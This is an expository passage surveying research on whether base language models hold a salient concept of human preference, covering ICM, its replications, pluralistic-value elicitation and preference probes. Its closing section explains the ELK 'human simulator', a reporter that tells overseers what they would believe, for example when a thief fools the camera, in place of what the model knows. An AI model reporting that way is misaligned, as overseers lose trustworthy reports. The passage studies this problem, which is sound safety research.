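*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a text reward model trained without preference labels. Fan and colleagues treated the real continuation of a web text as the chosen reply and the continuations of other texts as the rejected ones. A network could do well at this largely by matching topics, so the result is weak evidence for a concept of helpfulness.

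### Early evidence from prompting

The first experiments tested how well a base model could behave without post-training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without much planning, before there were any tests to optimise it for. The team then wrote about 200 pairs of better and worse replies, grouped into helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and miscellaneous, and measured how often each model favoured the better reply.

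The prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models did better with it. The most interesting gain was on harmlessness, because the assistant never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation in the 14 example conversations, so the models had no examples of either to copy. It seems that the prompt suggested a type of character and the models filled in its other traits from what they had learned in pretraining.

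Askell and colleagues were cautious about this. They had not tried to separate good values from general ability in their tests, and larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. They also worried that a prompt might only produce an imitation of a good assistant, such as one that implies it can book a flight when it can't.

A second experiment in the same paper added a stage between pretraining and training on preference data, in which the model learned to tell better from worse contributions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. With this stage, large models learned much more from 500 or 5,000 comparisons. It helped even when the later task was quite different, such as judging summaries after training on Stack Exchange. This suggests that something general about quality carries over between tasks, but that the base models did not have it ready for use, since the extra stage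 would otherwise have added little.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much post-training changes a model. Llama 2's chat version answered 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base version the text so far and checked how it ranked the chat version's next token. That token was the base version's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent. Most of the large differences were in words that set the tone, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

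These percentages may overstate how superficial post-training is. The base model was always continuing an answer that the chat model had started, and an answer that starts well is likely to continue well. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most in the first few words, which can determine whether the reply helps, refuses or rambles, and differed less as the reply went on.

Their second experiment avoids this problem because the base model writes the whole answer. The prompt, called URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the chat version's 4.67. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model also beat its tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, but the smallest Llama 2 base model scored just below its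 chat version.

Three examples can't teach a model much about medicine or cooking, so most of the content of these answers must have come from pretraining. But the examples did supply some human preferences. The smallest Llama 2 averaged 3.18 with ordinary example answers and 4.33 with URIAL, whose examples have friendly openings, numbered lists and closing summaries. Lin and colleagues modelled this style on ChatGPT and similar assistants, and suggest that those assistants acquired it from human feedback. The judges were OpenAI's post-trained models, which may be biased towards the same style, though they agreed with human judges on 87.8 per cent of comparisons.

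Both studies mostly show that a base model can produce good replies when given a good start. This is different from recognising the better of two replies, including when neither is good. ICM tests whether a base model can do that without human labels.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM starts with unlabelled statements, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and looks for the set of True and False labels that makes most sense to the base model as a whole. It scores a set of labels in two ways. The first is mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess each label after reading all the others:

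P = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and p is the probability the base model assigns to that label when the other examples are in its prompt. If the labels all follow from one concept the model has, the model can easily predict each one from the rest, and P is close to zero. If the labels are arbitrary, P is very negative.

The second part counts contradictions:

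I = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

where c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. For comparisons, the only rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The combined score is:

U = α · P − I

The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

They illustrate the score with four statements, lightly reworded here:

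1. Lying is more harmless than being honest.
2. Being honest is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a program's tests.

The table scores four ways of labelling them. The probabilities are invented, with α set to 50.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α · P | I | U |
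|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row's labels follow the ordinary idea of harmlessness. The second row reverses every label, so its labels are just as consistent, but they contradict what "harmless" means and the model predicts them less well. This is how ICM can distinguish True from False when CCS can't. The third row labels both honesty and cheating as harmless, and no single idea explains its labels.

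The last row shows a weakness. If every label is True, the next one is very easy to guess, and the penalty for contradictions in this example is too small to offset this. (The penalty is 4 because the sum counts each of the two contradictions twice.) Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising U left many contradictions in practice, so their search also repairs them directly.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all. The search therefore builds one up step by step:

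1. It labels a few statements at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another statement, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two statements involved and keeps whichever has the highest U.
4. It compares U before and after. If U has risen, the change stays. If U has fallen by d, the change stays with probability e^(−d/T).

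Suppose the random start labels statements 2 and 3 True. The search picks statement 4, and the model labels it True, which contradicts statement 3. Calling correct code harmless fits better with calling honesty harmless, so the repair changes the label of statement 3 to False. Statement 1 then gets the label False, which completes the labelling shown in the first row of the table.

T in the last step is called the temperature, and the technique, simulated annealing, is named after the slow cooling of metal. At step n of the search, T is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. The search accepts a fall of 5 in U about 61 per cent of the time at the first step and about 2 per cent of the time by step 1,000. This lets it move away from a bad set of labels early on and settle later. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

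Farquhar and colleagues objected that CCS allows every question to be answered either way, independently of the rest. ICM partly answers this objection, because changing one label makes the others harder to predict. But U has no term for helpfulness or truth, so if a model found political stance easier to predict than correctness, labels based on stance could score higher. Only the wording of the statements points ICM towards helpfulness. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement of the method, a researcher who had been replicating it called words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" "semantic anchors" and thought that they and the consistency rule accounted for much of the method's performance.

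Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the information in such labels comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log probability, which is the log probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM is similar, but each label depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones. The more coherent the answers are, the fewer bits the model needs to encode them. When there are too few correct labels to determine the rest, a standard remedy is to prefer the answers with the shortest description. Qiu and colleagues prove that measuring description length with the probability distribution closest to the one that generates correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest anyone can get in practice.

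The search therefore adds no information about what people prefer beyond what the model learned in pretraining. If the judgments of replies in the pretraining text are much like the raters', coherent labels will match the raters' choices. Otherwise, the labels can be coherent and wrong. Qiu and colleagues compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases until they fit together. Critics have long worried that reflective equilibrium can also produce views that are coherent but wrong.

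### What Wen and colleagues found

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models from the Llama 3.1 family, using three datasets. TruthfulQA has right and wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, GSM8K-verification has solutions to school mathematics problems, and Alpaca has the pairs of replies described earlier. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two, each on 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

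| Labels used in training | TruthfulQA | GSM8K-verification | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Gold labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | – |
| One human label per pair | – | – | 65.5 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |

On Alpaca, a model that labelled its own training data predicted the majority of four raters better than a model trained on people's choices. The lead is a modest 2.5 points, and with 933 test pairs, each accuracy has a sampling standard error of about 1.5 points. But even a tie would be impressive, since the base model received no outside labels.

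The Alpaca result is much lower than the TruthfulQA result, which might mean that base models represent preference less sharply than truth. It might also just reflect disagreement between raters. A majority of four is still a noisy label, and the noise ceiling for these pairs is unknown.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the base model has a concept of its own. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some gold labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. The ICM labels worked considerably better as examples in a prompt. Both sets had the same number of errors, so the difference must come from which examples were wrong. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's errors, unlike the random ones, fit the model's own idea of the task.

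They also tried leaving out the consistency rule. On TruthfulQA the results were only moderately worse, and the search rarely ended with the same label on everything, whereas on Alpaca it almost always did. Both tests used the 70-billion-parameter model, so this is a fairly direct comparison of salience. The model's concept of a true answer was usually salient enough to compete with the trivial pattern "everything is True", but its concept of a better reply was not. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as comparing two replies being more complicated than judging one answer, but this result is the paper's strongest evidence against the claim that preference is as salient as truth.

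ICM also works on tasks that people do poorly. It identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with gold labels, while human annotators reached 60 per cent. Other researchers have since applied it to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (June 2025) that they had used ICM to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Another Anthropic model, trained to judge preferences, rated this assistant's replies higher than those of a similar assistant trained with human labels. The paper's January 2026 revision reported an experiment with a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

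The examples were too long to fit into a single prompt, so the researchers needed a faster version of ICM. This version divides the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one part, and uses the result to relabel the part left out. When two labels conflict, it keeps the more confident one. The researchers labelled 5,000 comparisons this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model based on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products.

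The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. It also improved faster during training, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus, an even stronger model, scored both assistants. Anthropic probably trained this reward model on similar human labels. If so, it would tend to give higher scores to the assistant trained with human labels, which makes the tie more impressive. But a reward model may miss faults that people would notice, and no people compared the two assistants directly.

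People still wrote the description that the labels were based on, and Wen and colleagues say people would also need to check whether a model interprets such a description as intended.

The results for the reward models themselves are less favourable. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM gave results 6 per cent better on average than 512 human labels, but worse than 5,000 human labels. The difference was clearest on two difficult test sets, one of chat replies and one of mathematics. Most of the reward models were close to guessing on both, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66 per cent of the time, so the human labels contained information about the difficult pairs that ICM did not elicit. Surprisingly, the assistant trained without human labels still scored higher on chat. Perhaps telling apart very similar replies matters less in training an assistant than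 recognising clearly better ones.

### One example with a random label

The most important follow-up makes preference look even easier to elicit, and ICM less special. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested parts of ICM separately on the same datasets. One method put a few examples in the prompt with random labels, which carry no information about which replies are better. Yet on Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama model within one percentage point of its performance with gold-labelled examples.

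If the label carries no information, the example must help by showing the model what the task looks like and that the answer should be "True" or "False". The idea of a better reply then has to come from the model and from the words "helpful and harmless". Under the definition used here, this is about the strongest evidence of salience possible. Correct labels did help on GSM8K, where the model scored about 61 per cent with randomly labelled examples and about 68 per cent with 16 correctly labelled ones.

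Shrivastava and colleagues then combined two simple steps. Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, and a consistency step makes those predictions agree with each other. For Alpaca, the consistency step presents each pair to the model in both orders and labels as True whichever statement the model rates more likely to be true. Together, the two steps closed 91 to 99 per cent of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. On Alpaca and GSM8K, the consistency step was almost enough by itself.

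This helps explain why ICM fails on Alpaca without its consistency rule. A model that tends to answer "True" to everything may still be slightly more confident when the statement is correct. Asking about each comparison in both orders cancels out that tendency and leaves the small difference in confidence. So the preference information is easy to elicit, but only with a question designed to remove a stronger tendency.

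The replication also revealed problems with the original experiments. The prompts Wen and colleagues used ended in a stray space, after which Llama models mostly predict a number. This may have made the untrained models look worse than they were and so exaggerated the improvement from ICM. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule leaked information from the gold labels by requiring all answers to a question with the same gold label to get the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that is not the seat of a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model labels Rome as wrong, the rule makes it label the others as wrong too. This could have inflated the 90.9 per cent and the apparent gap between truth and preference. But removing the rule made only a moderate difference, so the leak can't explain most of the result.

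ICM was hard to reproduce. Using the original code and settings, Shrivastava and colleagues saw the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rise to about 75 per cent and then fall to about 46, which is worse than guessing, before the search had labelled 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires correct labels. The search is also slow. Each new label requires the model to reprocess all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. With the 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

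These problems weaken the case for ICM as a method much more than they weaken the case for a latent concept of preference. If a random label and a consistency check work nearly as well, eliciting the concept can't depend on one finely tuned search.

### What 30,000 labels add

The easy success may also mean that the test was easy. Shrivastava and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and call the conditions idealised. True and False were about equally common in the training data, every example had a definite answer, and no rival concept was more salient than the right one. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time and found no method that worked reliably. In one test they mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, hoping that a good method would give confident predictions for the mathematics and uncertain ones for the politics. That ability would matter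 for preference pairs too, since some of them, such as the two sudoku replies, may have no right answer.

The small training sets also made the test easier. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with gold labels rose by roughly ten points. The unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. ICM needed too much compute to test at this size, so it might have done better.

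The ten points show that there was more to learn about which replies people preferred, and that the base model did not supply it without labels. This rules out the explanation that random labels did as well as gold labels in a prompt because the model had already reached the noise ceiling, where nothing more can be learned about the raters' choices. At that ceiling, 30,000 labels would not have helped either.

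This is not specific to preference, because GSM8K improved by a similar amount. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) reports a similar limit for reinforcement learning on a model's own signals. These signals remain useful on small datasets but don't keep improving the model as training scales up.

Base models most plausibly have a salient but rough concept of a better reply, good enough to match a couple of thousand labels but not 30,000. It is less clear what models learn from the additional labels. In mathematics, they presumably get better at checking solutions, since whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on who labelled it. On Alpaca, they could get better at judging what helps people, or they could pick up the Alpaca labellers' habits, such as favouring longer replies. Either would raise accuracy on further Alpaca pairs, so we can't tell from the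 ten-point gain how much of it comes from a better concept of preference.

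## The view that there are many preferences and no single concept

On this view, there is often no correct preference beyond what particular labellers happen to choose. One person likes a short answer, another likes a thorough one, and neither is mistaken. A model trained on enough human writing would represent many sets of likes and dislikes, none of which would be "human preference". So when people ask whether extra labels improve a model's concept of preference or only teach it the labellers' habits, they are assuming a standard that, on this view, often doesn't exist.

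### Disagreement without error

If Ana thinks the capital of Australia is Canberra and Ben thinks it is Sydney, one of them is wrong, and they can check an atlas to find out which. But if Ana likes recipes that start with the ingredients and Ben likes them to start with the history of the dish, they could learn everything about both recipes and still disagree, without either being wrong. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. If much of preference is like this, then preference differs in kind from fact.

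Raters also disagree because their attention lapses or the instructions are unclear. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this noise and separates it from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce the noise but not the signal. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 preference pairs, each judged by three to five people. In 24 per cent of the pairs, raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), over 30 per cent of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset contain some disagreement, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of these cases.

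Raters agreed on most of the other pairs, so a single shared concept might still account for many of their preferences. But a few raters can agree by chance. If people in general split 80 to 20 on a pair, four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴). And disagreement can't be seen in most of the major public datasets, because they record one rater's choice or a single consensus label.

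Taking a vote doesn't always produce one ranking either, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. Suppose three raters rank three replies:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent. Majority preferences therefore need not form a ranking, though the example doesn't show how common such cycles are in real data.

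### What consistency rules can pick out

The view also has a structural argument behind it, about what a method could find without labels:

1. Without labels, a method has only three things to go on: rules that the correct labels must obey, whatever the model represents prominently, and the wording of the prompt.
2. A consistent preference obeys two rules. It is antisymmetric, so if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. It is also transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
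3. Any score produces choices that obey both rules, because numbers do. If the higher score always wins, A and B can't both beat each other, and there are no circles.
4. Length, politeness and cheerfulness are all scores.
5. Therefore the rules can't distinguish preference from length, politeness or cheerfulness.

The rules exclude many possible sets of choices. Ten replies to one request make 45 pairs, and there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to pick a winner in every pair. Transitivity leaves only the 3,628,800 that match a ranking of the ten replies. These include the ranking by length and the ranking of every rater with consistent tastes. In a dataset with only two replies per request, such as Alpaca, transitivity never applies.

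A search for consistency might even favour a proxy such as text length over what most people want, because majority votes can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) and rankings by length cannot.

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) illustrates the argument by extending CCS to rankings. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues trained probes to score each item in a list, using losses that reward clear gaps between items. One loss also rules out circular orderings. The probes ordered items better than prompting did with two small models, and at least as well with a larger one. The researchers used the same losses to order countries by size, people by wealth, adjectives by intensity and product reviews by how favourable they were. The criterion came from the prompt, which contained phrases such as "The size of Canada is", and from the items themselves, because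 nothing in the losses refers to size or wealth.

One reply is that the same argument applies to truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups satisfies CCS, yet probes trained with labels do find truth directions. The structural argument therefore limits what a method can find from consistency alone, not what a model represents.

Truth keeps some advantage over preference, though, because facts constrain each other. "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe" imply "Paris is in Europe", and a method could include rules for such implications. Liking one recipe implies almost nothing about which poem a person likes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that extra rules would exclude trivial features such as "Banana", but not the beliefs of people the model can simulate. They also doubt that a model has few enough truth-like features for researchers to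 list them all and identify the right one.

Even if they are right, one of the features on the list could be the correct one. If researchers found features for Ana's and Ben's beliefs about capital cities, an atlas would show which to keep, but no reference book would help them choose between features for Ana's and Ben's tastes in recipes.

This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because a question about preference has a right answer once someone specifies whose preference is meant. For example, "Ana prefers the recipe that starts with the ingredients" is a fact that Ana can confirm. The claim that there is no single concept then becomes a claim that the model needs to be told whose preference is meant, which experiments can test by including or omitting that information.

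### When nobody specifies whose preference

Wen and colleagues also ran CCS on their three datasets as a baseline for ICM. The table compares the accuracy of CCS, in per cent, with that of their best fine-tuned model. The last column shows CCS's gain over chance (50 per cent) as a share of that model's gain.

| Dataset | CCS | Best fine-tuned model | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 67 | 78.1 | 60 |
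| TruthfulQA | 63 | 92.0 | 31 |
| Alpaca | 53 | 68.0 | 17 |

The 53 per cent accuracy on Alpaca is close to chance. Wen and colleagues reported the result for the best layer and the better of the two ways of assigning true and false. On 933 test pairs, choosing the better assignment would alone raise random guessing to an average of just over 51 per cent, and choosing the best of many layers would raise it further.

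Noisy labels can't easily explain the result. If raters' mistakes affect all pairs equally, they pull CCS and the fine-tuned model towards 50 per cent in the same proportion, so the last column stays the same. The form of the task may partly explain the result, because an Alpaca prompt contains two whole replies and a claim comparing them, which is more complicated than a single answer. In any case, the failure is due more to CCS than to the model, since ICM reached 68 per cent with the same single consistency rule. ICM added the model's own predictions of the labels, made from prompts that contained the words "helpful and harmless". This fits the structural argument, which predicts that consistency contributes little by itself and that success depends mostly on how the model interprets those words.

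Wen and colleagues' test with poems about the sun is a clearer case of a prompt that omits the rater's preferences. Exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and the reader preferred that one, but the base model was told only to judge which poem was better. The researchers designed the task to be impossible, so ICM's failure is weak evidence about ordinary preferences. The model may well have found a coherent set of labels based on an idea of good poetry that this reader didn't share. The task would presumably have been easy if the prompt had mentioned that the reader loves poems about the sun.

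Few real raters have such arbitrary tastes. People's preferences tend to correlate with one another and with age, country or politics, and the model's training data contains a great deal about all of these. A short description of the rater might therefore be enough for the model to infer their preferences.

### Eliciting the values of a group

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested this by running ICM separately for several groups. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B predicted how people in Turkey would answer survey questions, such as whether the government should do more to reduce inequality. The instruction-tuned version then received a description of the group, with these predictions as examples, and answered new questions. Its answer to a survey question counted as correct if it matched the group's most common answer.

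The table shows the results in per cent, except for the last row, where a language model scored written answers out of 5 for how well they represented the group.

| Dataset | Groups | Examples labelled by ICM | Examples with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| OpinionQA | US Democrats, Republicans and Independents | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Persona-Tailoring | People who like four different styles of reply | 78.7 | 79.2 |
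| OvertonBench | US political groups | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Persona-Tailoring is the closest to ordinary preference data. The model chooses which of two replies better suits a particular person, such as someone who wants brief facts or someone who wants gentle encouragement. No single ranking of replies could suit both, but the model did about as well with its own labels as with correct ones.

Mahbub and colleagues also changed labels at random, keeping overall accuracy the same, so that the labels were no longer consistent with one another. Performance fell by about eight points on both surveys, and on GlobalOpinionQA the model did no better with these examples than with none. The model apparently gets more information about a group from consistent answers than from equally accurate but inconsistent ones, which suggests that it represents the group's views as a whole and not only question by question.

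The examples did not help equally for every group. They raised accuracy a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered it for Brazil. They also helped for Democrats and Republicans, but not for Independents. The result for Independents is the original problem on a smaller scale, since people with very different opinions call themselves Independents and the label is therefore little help in predicting what any of them thinks.

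For Nigeria, the researchers then added one human answer to each run of the search, for the question the model was least certain about. Accuracy rose by more than thirty points, to 70 per cent. When the question was chosen at random, accuracy was only 42 per cent. One answer can't teach a model much about Nigeria, so most of the necessary information was probably already in the model, and the first search had found the wrong pattern.

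These experiments are good evidence that base models represent many preferences and that a few words can select among them. They are weaker evidence about what the groups really value. Mahbub and colleagues point out that the labels reflect patterns in text, which may misrepresent places with little presence on the internet. The results are also consistent with the model having either a separate concept for each group's preferences or one general concept of what a given person would want.

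### Whose preferences post-training strengthens

Mahbub and colleagues ran the search on a base model because earlier research had found that base models reflect the values of different countries better than post-trained ones do. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, report a similar pattern in models' activations. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, which also records each rater's background. They grouped the conversations by the raters' location and age and plotted the activations for chosen and rejected replies.

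In base models, the two sets of activations for PRISM mostly overlapped but had clearly different centres, as they did for standard preference datasets. In the post-trained versions, the centres for PRISM were much closer together or coincided, but those for standard datasets were up to 40 per cent further apart than in the base models.

A natural reading is that post-training makes the preferences of people like the raters more salient and other people's harder to detect, rather than making human preference in general more salient. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that aligned models are poor judges on behalf of populations outside the mainstream, and they describe the structure in PRISM as "erased".

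That word is too strong for the evidence. The published plot for PRISM comes from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and the reported statistical tests cover the standard datasets. A probe might still read a distinction that isn't prominent in a plot, as probes did with sentiment in the film reviews that ended in random words. PRISM also differs from the standard datasets in its conversations as well as its raters. A better test would be to have several groups rate the same replies, and then compare probes for each group before and after post-training.

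Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe for one group, Africans aged 18 to 24, on 500 of the group's labelled examples. They used it to label about 27,000 PRISM pairs and trained models on those labels. In six of eight comparisons, these models wrote replies more similar to the group's reference replies than did models trained on all of the group's own labels. The researchers measured similarity by comparing numerical summaries of the texts, which is a crude substitute for asking members of the group. Without a second probe trained on another group, we cannot know whether the first learned this group's preferences or more general ones.

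### The model's own preferences

A post-trained model also has something like preferences of its own, and these can differ from its concept of what people prefer. Someone who asks for help with a scam would prefer a reply that helps. An assistant trained to be harmless tends to refuse, so a probe fitted to the assistant's choices should score the refusal higher, even if the model accurately represents what the user wants.

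Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied such choices in post-trained versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to carry out. They used its choices to calculate a score for each of 6,000 tasks, which included mathematics problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations.

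On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics excluded from the probes' training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate text-encoding model predicted the scores less accurately, so the Gemma and Qwen probes probably used more than information about the tasks' topics.

In Gemma, the direction also controls choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. As the amount they added went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random direction had no effect. They found no comparable effect in Qwen, so the evidence for that model is only that a probe can decode its choices.

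The tests with personas bear most directly on whether there is one concept or many. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play various characters, such as a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist and an evil person. The evil character's scores for tasks had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant. When a probe trained on the default assistant read the activations of Gemma in the evil role, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's own scores. If the probe had learned only the assistant's tastes, that correlation should have been about −0.15. For every pairing of the seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's choices better than the first persona's scores did. Steering with the assistant's direction also worked on the other characters, and could make the evil one choose harmless tasks.

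In another test, the model read 500 harmful replies and 500 harmless ones on the same topics. The probe scored the harmless replies 4.5 points higher on average when Gemma was the default assistant, but scored the harmful ones about 1 point higher when Gemma was in the evil role. The probe on Qwen also shifted toward the harmful replies in the evil role, but still scored the harmless ones higher. The probe on the text encoder did not reverse. Gemma's probe usually scores true statements above false ones, and this reversed when Gemma played a compulsive liar.

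These results point to something between one concept and many. Gemma seems to have a partly shared representation of what is good by the current character's standards, with the context supplying those standards. If base models do something similar as they continue texts by different writers, a single concept of what is good by a given person's standards would be enough to explain the success of Mahbub and colleagues, without a separate concept for each country.

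But a correlation of 0.24 is weak, and each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. Probes trained on either the default Qwen or a version fine-tuned to be a sadist didn't transfer to the other. The researchers also found several perpendicular directions that predicted choices. And since both models were post-trained, extending the results to base models is a guess.

A shared direction of this kind would be easier to find without labels than a hundred separate ones, but relying on it would be risky because the replies it scores as good would change with the character the prompt evokes.

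### One person with conflicting priorities

Gilg and colleagues could give every task one score for each persona, but a person's preferences may not fit a single score. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a person who judges by several standards and has no fixed way of trading them off. In their example, a runaway trolley will hit either 1,000 strangers or the person's mother. Someone who wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect family may have no settled answer. If a survey requires them to choose, their response will look exactly like a confident choice in the data.

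Flanigan and Si distinguish this kind of conflict from indifference, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Being torn between two replies is very different from not caring about either, but the Bradley–Terry model can represent both only as a small difference in scores, with some randomness in the choices. They prove that this model and its relatives are a special case of their own, in which a single score represents all of a person's priorities.

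Some priorities don't apply to single choices. Suppose a rater wants an assistant to be equally critical of all political parties. Whether a harsh reply about one party is good then depends on how the assistant answers questions about the others, and no pair of replies contains that information. Flanigan and Si prove that for the most extreme priorities of this kind, comparisons of single cases can't reveal that the priorities exist, even to a researcher who suspects they do. When the priorities are less extreme, the rater may look inconsistent.

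Their simulations use simple decision rules, not language models, but the argument applies wherever pairwise choices serve as evidence of what people value. They also suggest a partial remedy: letting people report that they can't decide. In the simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. It would also help with probes. People often write about being torn, so a base model may well represent indecision, but a dataset of forced choices has no label for it. A probe that correctly detected a rater's indecision would still have to select one option, which would differ from the rater's recorded choice about half the time.

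## The view that the salient concept is only a proxy for preference

Pretraining text probably contains much more evidence about what people approve of than about whether they were right to approve. For example, when people thank a stranger online for a diet plan, they have usually just read it, so they know whether it sounded sensible and friendly but not whether it will work. Only a few come back months later to say what happened. A model trained on this text could therefore end up with a clear, easily found concept of approval and only a faint concept of what people would want if they knew the consequences.

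This would be hard to detect in ordinary experiments. People tend to approve of things that help them, so in most pairs the reply they approve of is also the one that helps them more, and either concept could explain ICM's accuracy on Alpaca. Approval is also easier to predict from the text of a reply, because the text shows tone, confidence and conventional opinions but not consequences. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose simple methods did well on Alpaca, warn that such methods may fail where people's beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong.

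### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues described a precise version of this worry in 2021, using the vault with the diamond. They add a reporter to the network that predicts what the camera will show. The reporter is a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and it can use everything the predictor has computed. People train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes they can't follow.

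Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's representation of the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" uses only the video and the vault's actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
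| A clumsy thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture | No | Yes | Yes |

On scenes like the first two, both reporters have the same loss, so the labels can't determine which one training will produce. If a scene like the third gets into the training data, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the human's mistake. Any systematic human error has this effect. Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising the reporter only when people are confident its answer is wrong, and training another AI to point out how a label might be mistaken. They were more hopeful about dealing with mistaken labels this way than about solving the problem that remains when every label is correct.

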